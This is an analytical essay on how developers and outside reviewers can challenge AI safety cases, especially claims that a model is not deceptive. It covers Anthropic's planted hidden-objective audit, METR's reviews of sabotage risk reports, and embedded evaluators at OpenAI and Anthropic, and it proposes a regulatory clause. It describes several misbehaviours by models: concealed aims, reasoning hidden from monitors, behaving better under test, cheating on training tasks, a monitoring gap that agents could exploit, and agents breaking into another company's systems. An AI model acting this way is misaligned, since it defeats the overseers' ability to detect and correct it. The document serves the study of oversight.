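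British nuclear operators grade each proposed change by how bad the consequences of getting it wrong could be. Changes in the highest grade need an independent nuclear safety assessment by people who had no part in writing the safety case. These assessors can be the operator's own employees if they report through a separate line of management. The proposal then goes to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which usually includes outsiders, and on to the regulator. The committee only advises, so managers can overrule it, but the operator's licence requires the operator to tell the regulator when it rejects the committee's advice and explain why.

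Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for weaknesses in its colleagues' safety arguments. On the IEC scale it would probably count as an independent department, and METR as an independent organisation. Unlike the nuclear committee, neither has a link to a regulator that can refuse permission.

### Assigned critics and real sceptics

A company can tell some of its own staff to argue against a safety case. Experiments on group decisions suggest that this is better than no criticism but not as good as including someone who really disagrees. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory studies of devil's advocates and found that people who received an expert's recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received the recommendation alone.

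In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to believe the position he was assigned to argue, and one known to reject it. Real dissenters, who had not been assigned the role, stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related study, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A safety case author might likewise become more confident after hearing out an appointed critic.

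In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies in groups of three. Some groups agreed on the best option from the start and others didn't. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that favoured the option they preferred, and real disagreement reduced this more than a devil's advocate did.

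These experiments measured ideas and reading choices in short exercises, not faults found in a long technical document. They still give a developer a reason to seek reviewers who doubt its conclusion instead of assigning the role to whoever is free. Before showing candidates the safety case, the developer could ask them to estimate how likely the model is to be deceptive, and then include some whose estimates are well above the developer's own.

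Sceptics have their own biases, as the research on apes and language showed, so a team made up entirely of people who expect deception would judge a safety case poorly. Even a reviewer with the right attitude needs enough time to examine the evidence, or they end up trusting someone else's reading of it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the outsiders who investigated was Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make researchers worse at finding the truth. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later wrote that those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

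### Auditors who do not know the answer

When reviewers find nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can tell whether they missed something. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking other people to find it.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a chatbot on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. The chatbot also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The team trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

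Four teams that knew nothing about the training had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, as a customer could, and did not find the aim.

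Having the least access probably explains why one team failed, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team that failed was the one with the least access.

METR doubts that the exercise reveals much about real models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found it unsurprising that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour. The training data also contained documents describing the planted biases, which wouldn't exist for a model that developed an aim by accident. And because the exercise included no model without a planted aim, it couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly report one. Anthropic's later audits also caught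 most planted faults, but few were made hard to find.

### Reviewing Anthropic's first risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, along with reviews by the Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, write that both reviews endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low but questioned some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticisms, and thought that more time might have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

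METR's review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, samples of test data and written answers to its questions. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

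The first answer may have been honest. Someone who expects the answer to be "negligible" has little reason to search training records to check. METR, which had no stake in the answer, asked for the details, and a premise in the argument that the model was not hiding anything turned out to be weaker than the developer had thought.

METR still disputed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that a deceptive motive would therefore have shown up somewhere in what it wrote. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training not to mention certain things, without ever writing out a plan to do so. For the same reason, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out the possibility that the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

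Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how to interpret evidence on cheating. During training, Opus 4 sometimes found ways to score well without doing the task, and Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught. That could teach a model to stop cheating or to hide it better. Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic found this reassuring because it expected a model that was learning to hide its cheating to drop the mentions faster. METR said that nobody knew what rates to expect in that case. Without a prediction made in advance, equal rates could support either interpretation.

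An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new. METR rated none of them severe enough to change the conclusion. It said its main disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

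The review improved the argument but did not change its conclusion, which may have been right. However, METR started from Anthropic's draft, including its conclusion, and soon received a draft of the internal review as well, so the two endorsements are weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check that their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one when it published.

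METR does not always endorse what it reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research, and it kept this judgement in an updated review. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews were not about deception, but they show that METR disagrees when it sees reason to, which makes its agreement elsewhere more informative.

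METR also reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and published both reviews. It recommends that readers use the first review, which covers the argument as Anthropic originally sent it. Publishing both is good practice, because a reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell how much the reviewers had to correct.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

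METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

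Two outside researchers found ways around OpenAI's monitor in three weeks. This is directly relevant to safety cases that rely on monitoring because nobody can show that a model is honest. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public learned only the outline. The researchers had agreed to publish a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

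In September, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would have some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on each assessment's needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

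Apollo's assessment comes closest to a test of the non-deception claim. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, lists the four claims they will test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
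- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

This evaluation follows the design Apollo proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), where the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Testing stated claims one at a time makes it hard for a developer to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected the misbehaviour. The four claims also don't cover every kind of deception. OpenAI's models could satisfy all four and still invent a test result to please a user, which is deceptive but doesn't subvert any safeguard.

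Apollo may examine code, datasets, training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

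Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it also lets the developer choose whether to confirm the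 most awkward things its staff say, and readers may learn that the developer refused without learning what it refused to confirm.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also hear disputes over access or redactions that OpenAI's executives don't resolve. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked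 to see and what OpenAI refused.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

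Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire may do useful work, but of the four it is the least like a challenge team.

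### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

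Suppose 20 employees know how OpenAI trained a model, and four of them know about an exception that weakens its safety case. A reviewer who interviews one of the 20 at random has a 20 per cent chance of hearing about the exception, and one who interviews five has a 72 per cent chance. Now suppose the company approves ten people for interviews, and only one of them knows. Five interviews then give a 50 per cent chance. If none of the ten knows, more interviews with them won't help. This can happen without the company intending it, because managers naturally recommend senior people who explain the system well, and the people who deal with the exceptions may know more about them.

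Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three have a grievance, but they saw some of the negotiations. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, and he worries that this will discourage other staff from talking to assessors.

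Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four partners are credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the most important check for the Nimrod, because BAE had procedures and did not follow them.

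Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, however, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

The narrow scope is easier to defend than the restrictions on which staff could be interviewed. A team that spends four months on four precise questions may learn more than one that spends a week without a specific focus. But OpenAI could keep Apollo's four questions exactly as they are and let any employee answer them. This would have little downside for OpenAI unless an employee had something unfavorable to say.

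### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said Faculty's staff would have access "comparable to an employee's" when running tests. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would not obviously benefit from finding a leading model unsafe to adopt.

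METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October, looks stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover.

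Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "embedded evaluator" whether the developer could have blocked the report.

| Assessment | What the assessors examine | Main limit on access | Main limit on publishing |
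|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | Monitoring of OpenAI's own agents | One researcher from each, accompanied on site | Broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to | Staff accounts need attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of alignment | OpenAI decides requests for more | Nothing on internal-only models |
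| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legal material or model design | Redactions that METR can question publicly |

Even favourable terms can leave readers with little evidence to check. In a separate project, METR used internal data and interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

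Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument is reasonable for a finding about speed, because the evidence largely shows how to achieve it. It would be much weaker for a finding about deception, because an example of a model lying to its overseers rarely tells a competitor how to build a better model. A developer that redacted such an example on commercial grounds would need to justify the redaction more fully.

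None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a release, and the findings often arrive too late to influence one. METR published its review of the February risk report in May and its review of the August report in November, after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December, so it can't finish before 2027. A reviewer who takes three months can correct the next safety case, but by then people are already using the model covered by the last one.

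## What could a standard require, and how would anyone check it?

METR got better terms from Anthropic than any assessor got from OpenAI, and either company could offer worse terms next year. A standard could set the terms for every developer and also require counter-arguments and hazard analysis. It could build on several existing texts that deal with challenges to a safety argument.

### What engineering standards require

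Under the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK Ministry of Defence published the year after XV230 was lost, the arguments and evidence in a safety case should be "challenged in an attempt to refute them" throughout the system's life. The standard uses the term "counter-evidence" for anything that could undermine an accepted argument, and the safety case should document how people search for it, record it and act on it. That covers most of what Leveson wants from an author. But wording like this sets no minimum effort, so a contractor who spends only one afternoon on the search can still document it.

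UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, leaves the author less choice. It lists many topics and known pitfalls that the safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It also ties claims to measurements with thresholds, called safety performance indicators. If a safety case assumes that a car almost never brakes too late for a cyclist, but fleet data show this happening more often than the threshold allows, the claim has failed and the company must respond. An AI developer could treat a non-deception claim the same way, for example by tracking how often a coding agent's test reports disagree with the logs. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company.

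The other two standards are mostly about form. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out the parts that an assurance case must have, such as claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. Version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation standard (2021) added an extension that lets an author draw one claim or piece of evidence as a challenge to another, and mark an element as defeated. The extension is a better way to record a doubt than colouring a box yellow, but it is optional.

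### What AI laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its safety and security chapter describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and signing is voluntary. For each new model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and the signatory must update the report if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification.

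This requires an argument plus a small amount of evidence against it. If the developer makes the conditions specific, the list could work like the limit of 350 cracks at Hunterston. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* copies the requirement almost word for word and describes the general process, but gives no example of such a condition. A lenient reader would accept "We would reconsider if new evidence emerged" as a condition, although it commits the company to nothing.

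To counter selective reporting, the code also requires signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A random sample is much better than one the author picked, but five is a small number. If a model misleads the user in 3 per cent of transcripts, five random transcripts have only a 14 per cent chance of including an example, and a reader would need about 100 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

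A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't require them to look for flaws in the developer's written justification.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but requires less. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far it used outside evaluators. It doesn't have to argue that the risk is acceptable, present the case against its own conclusions or hire a reviewer. It faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. There is an exception for statements that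 were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover an author who sincerely believes a biased safety case.

SB 53 also requires developers to report some deception by their models to the state as an incident, normally within 15 days. The requirement applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must first notice the behavior and conclude that it was deceptive.

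A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute could become the law's first test and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Because SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, violations are harder to prove when that framework is vague.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. How well these guard against bias depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own procedures could pass a poor safety case that followed them perfectly, whereas one who reads the argument and the raw results could find the three failed tests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company endorsed two California bills on who may audit after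 they passed the state legislature in September. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the companies have promised to have an outside reviewer but are not legally required to.

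### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026

OpenAI's guidelines are the most detailed of these texts on how to challenge a safety argument, and they are a company's advice to itself and its competitors. OpenAI wrote that before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, they should have to produce structured safety documentation covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents.

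Several of the safeguards described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* protect the evidence for a claim that a model is not deceptive. Under them, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and block the run if the rate passes a set threshold. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, and developers should keep transcripts of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

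OpenAI's guidelines also call for "dissents (pre-mortems)", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This is a low-effort version of a counter-case, and it makes the guidelines the only one of these AI texts that explicitly provides for an argument against the developer's conclusion.

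OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review the documentation for a training run, and that each be able to veto the run. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and any incidents in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to care about the safety case, but it could also make them reluctant to classify an event as an incident. It would be better to judge them on whether they reported problems early.

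Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, because the three veto holders all come from one level of management. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

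By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions. A standard would have to replace "may" with "shall" and list the decisions covered.

### Comparing the three countermeasures

None of these texts combines all three countermeasures. The countermeasures act on different errors, so a standard that required only the cheapest one would leave some of the bias in place.

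| | Required counter-arguments | Analysis that starts from hazards | Independent challenge team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias it acts on | Authors seek support for the claim and explain away bad results | Authors choose a convenient claim and leave out awkward hazards | Reviewers start from the author's conclusion |
| Strength of evidence | Fair for one pointed question in short experiments; for safety cases, mainly one company's account | Small trials with mixed results, and none that measured deception | Good that outsiders find errors; weak that they change decisions |
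| Cost | Low: staff time and some false alarms | Moderate: weeks or months of engineers' work | High: scarce specialists, wide access and the risk of leaks |
| How it becomes a ritual | Authors raise doubts they can easily answer | Staff copy the last model's hazard list | The company picks friendly reviewers or gives them too little time |
| What an auditor could inspect | Who raised each doubt and when, and what changed as a result | Whether the hazard list came before the main claim, and which design changes followed | Contracts, refused requests, interview lists and hours spent |

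The evidence in the table is strongest on finding errors and weakest on preventing harm. That's a reason to prefer a cheap requirement that leaves records, which a regulator could use to judge whether the requirement was worth keeping.

A challenge team that sees only the reported results can't know about a test the authors discarded, and neither can someone writing a counter-case from the safety case alone. So the standard also needs to require a complete record of the tests.

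Medicine has tried something similar. In 2000 the United States opened a public registry where researchers could record what a clinical trial would measure before they knew its results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed in those years, so the registry may not explain the whole drop, but it is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing favourable measurements after seeing the results.

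### A sample clause

A clause on claims that a model is not deceptive could require the three countermeasures and such a record. It would apply whenever a developer relied on the claim to continue training the model, use it more widely inside the company or release it.

1. Before running the tests it intends to cite, the developer shall write down which statements by the model the claim covers, and which people and automated monitors. It shall also state what result or incident would make it withdraw the claim.
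2. The developer's systems shall automatically log every evaluation run that could bear on the claim, from the moment it starts, where the authors of the safety case cannot edit the entries. Anyone who excludes a run shall record the reason and check the passing runs for the same fault.
3. The developer shall list the harms that could follow if people relied on false information from the model, whether it lied or made a mistake. For each harm, it shall name a safeguard that would still work if the claim were false, or state that there is none.
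4. People outside the authoring team, including at least one from outside the company, shall write the strongest argument that the evidence does not justify the claim. They shall see the log, and interview staff of their own choosing, before they read the safety case. The developer shall tell all staff in writing what they may discuss.
5. The developer shall answer each doubt in writing and mark it as removed, reduced or accepted. A named manager shall sign for the accepted doubts and give a judgement on their combined risk.
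6. Whoever makes the decision shall receive both arguments together. Anyone who proceeds against the counter-case shall send written reasons to a body with the power to reverse the decision.
7. The developer shall publish the claim, a summary of the counter-case approved by the people who wrote it, and a list of the kinds of information it withheld from them.

The first item makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret a bad result. If the developer had written "we will withdraw the claim if the model falsifies a tool's output to make its work look successful", it could not later call such an event an understandable lapse and keep the claim. It could still argue that the condition had been too strict, as EDF did when it raised its limit on cracks, but it would have to do so openly.

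The third item would often make the claim less important, because a developer that can name a good safeguard for every harm may not need to show that the model is honest. Where a harm has no good safeguard, the decision-maker can see that the company is trusting the model.

The fourth item sets the same lower standard of proof that DeepMind's reviewers set for themselves, so an author can't dismiss the counter-case because it doesn't prove deception.

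All this might take a small group a couple of weeks for a narrow claim, such as one about a coding agent's test reports, but it could take months for a broad claim about a frontier model's aims. Lehane thinks frontier requirements should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, which would spare small companies the work.

### A developer who complies on paper

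A developer with a release date to meet might treat the clause as a form to fill in and choose a narrow claim that it can support. For example, it might claim that the model "does not knowingly misreport test results to users", then cite this to justify giving the model access to the company's security systems. Every later step could be done properly and still address the wrong claim. An auditor can catch this by asking what would go wrong in the security systems if the claim were true but the model lied about something else.

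A standard could also require a complete log of test runs. Without one, engineers could try out the tests on a personal machine, adjust the model until it passes, and only then start the official runs. They could also test many versions of the model. If an unsuitable version has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test suite by luck, and the team tries 20 such versions, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The developer would then truthfully report in the safety case that the released version passed. A complete log would also show readers the other 19 versions.

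An auditor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with records kept for other reasons, such as bills for computing time. If 5 per cent of evaluation runs are missing from the log, an auditor who looks up 60 runs picked at random from the computing records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. But if the developer hid one embarrassing run out of 200, the same check would find it only 30 per cent of the time. The check is good at detecting careless logging but would probably miss a single deliberate deletion, so the logging has to be automatic.

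If a standard requires a counter-case, a developer could comply by giving a friendly consultant three days and accepting a list of doubts about formatting. The auditor could compare this list with doubts from elsewhere, including those in the counter-case to the company's previous model. The auditor could also secretly plant mistakes in the version that the challenge team receives. Suppose the team finds six of ten planted mistakes, along with 12 real ones. If real mistakes are about as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real ones, and the team missed about eight. Planted mistakes are probably easier to find, so the true number is likely to be higher. The auditor could also identify a team that didn't read the documents, because it would find none. The auditor must remove all the planted mistakes afterwards.

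The written answers are the easiest part to fake. A manager could mark all 15 doubts as accepted and write the same sentence after each, so the auditor would have to ask the manager to explain a few of them aloud. The auditor could also check timestamps, and wouldn't need to understand the model to see a problem if the decision-maker approved 300 pages of argument 20 minutes after receiving them.

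Even a sincere objection can have no effect. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. The New York Times reporters saw the messages and write that the executives ignored them. A log of dissents would have recorded the warning, but the sixth item would also have required someone to explain in writing why the work should go ahead.

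OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could receive those reasons. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports this, finds it encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The group also sees signs that OpenAI's nonprofit may not be supervising the company as independently as it should.

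Staff also need to know what they can tell a reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that fear and unclear rules were weakening outside accountability. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports OpenAI's reply that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of discussing its secret model designs with an outside safety researcher.

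An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. But if the rules were as clear as OpenAI says, the company could easily give them in writing to every employee and assessor, as the fourth item requires. If the rules were unclear, nervous employees would tell assessors little, even if the assessors were free to choose whom to interview.

Experience in medicine also suggests that developers would often comply only on paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans the researchers had recorded in advance. In 58 of them, the published article left out planned measurements or added new ones without explanation, even though the journals had endorsed rules against this. Goldacre's team could find the discrepancies only because the earlier plans existed, and an auditor of safety cases would likewise need plans recorded in advance.

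David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework before leaving the company, thinks rules of this kind don't go deep enough. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He is probably right that a careless company could satisfy any clause. But a regulator can't inspect a company's culture directly, and some of the best available signs of it are the records the clause creates, such as how long people spent reading and what they did with bad news.

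### Require it now, or wait?

Lehane argues that Congress should act now, even if the law is imperfect, because "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He wants the law to make developers monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that they have effective safeguards. OpenAI has commercial reasons to prefer one national law that also binds its competitors, but its proposal would bind OpenAI too, and the company says it now supports some state bills it had previously declined to endorse.

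Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since gone further. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But its published scores come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so the developer would be assessing its own model's capability before the safety argument began.

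In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature regulation, and even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But he also thought that research alone could take decades to mature, so he wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and keep improving them. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves its main open questions. The clause's written answers would let critics check these things.

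Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised developers for setting numerical thresholds in their safety frameworks without rigorous justification, and wanted them held accountable when they wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe. She proposed substantially revising the frameworks and adding others to complement them. Measurement is a worse problem for deception, because developers often don't find out that they were wrong.

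The worry about false assurance is closest to Ryan Greenblatt's view that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and to Leveson's fear of countries adopting the format without the staff to challenge it. The worry is serious because people relax when they think someone has checked. If a company's engineers review half of an AI agent's reports, but only one in ten after an official finding that the agent is honest, the share of false reports that nobody checks rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The requirement would then have to cut the number of false reports by 44 per cent to keep the number that go unchecked from rising.

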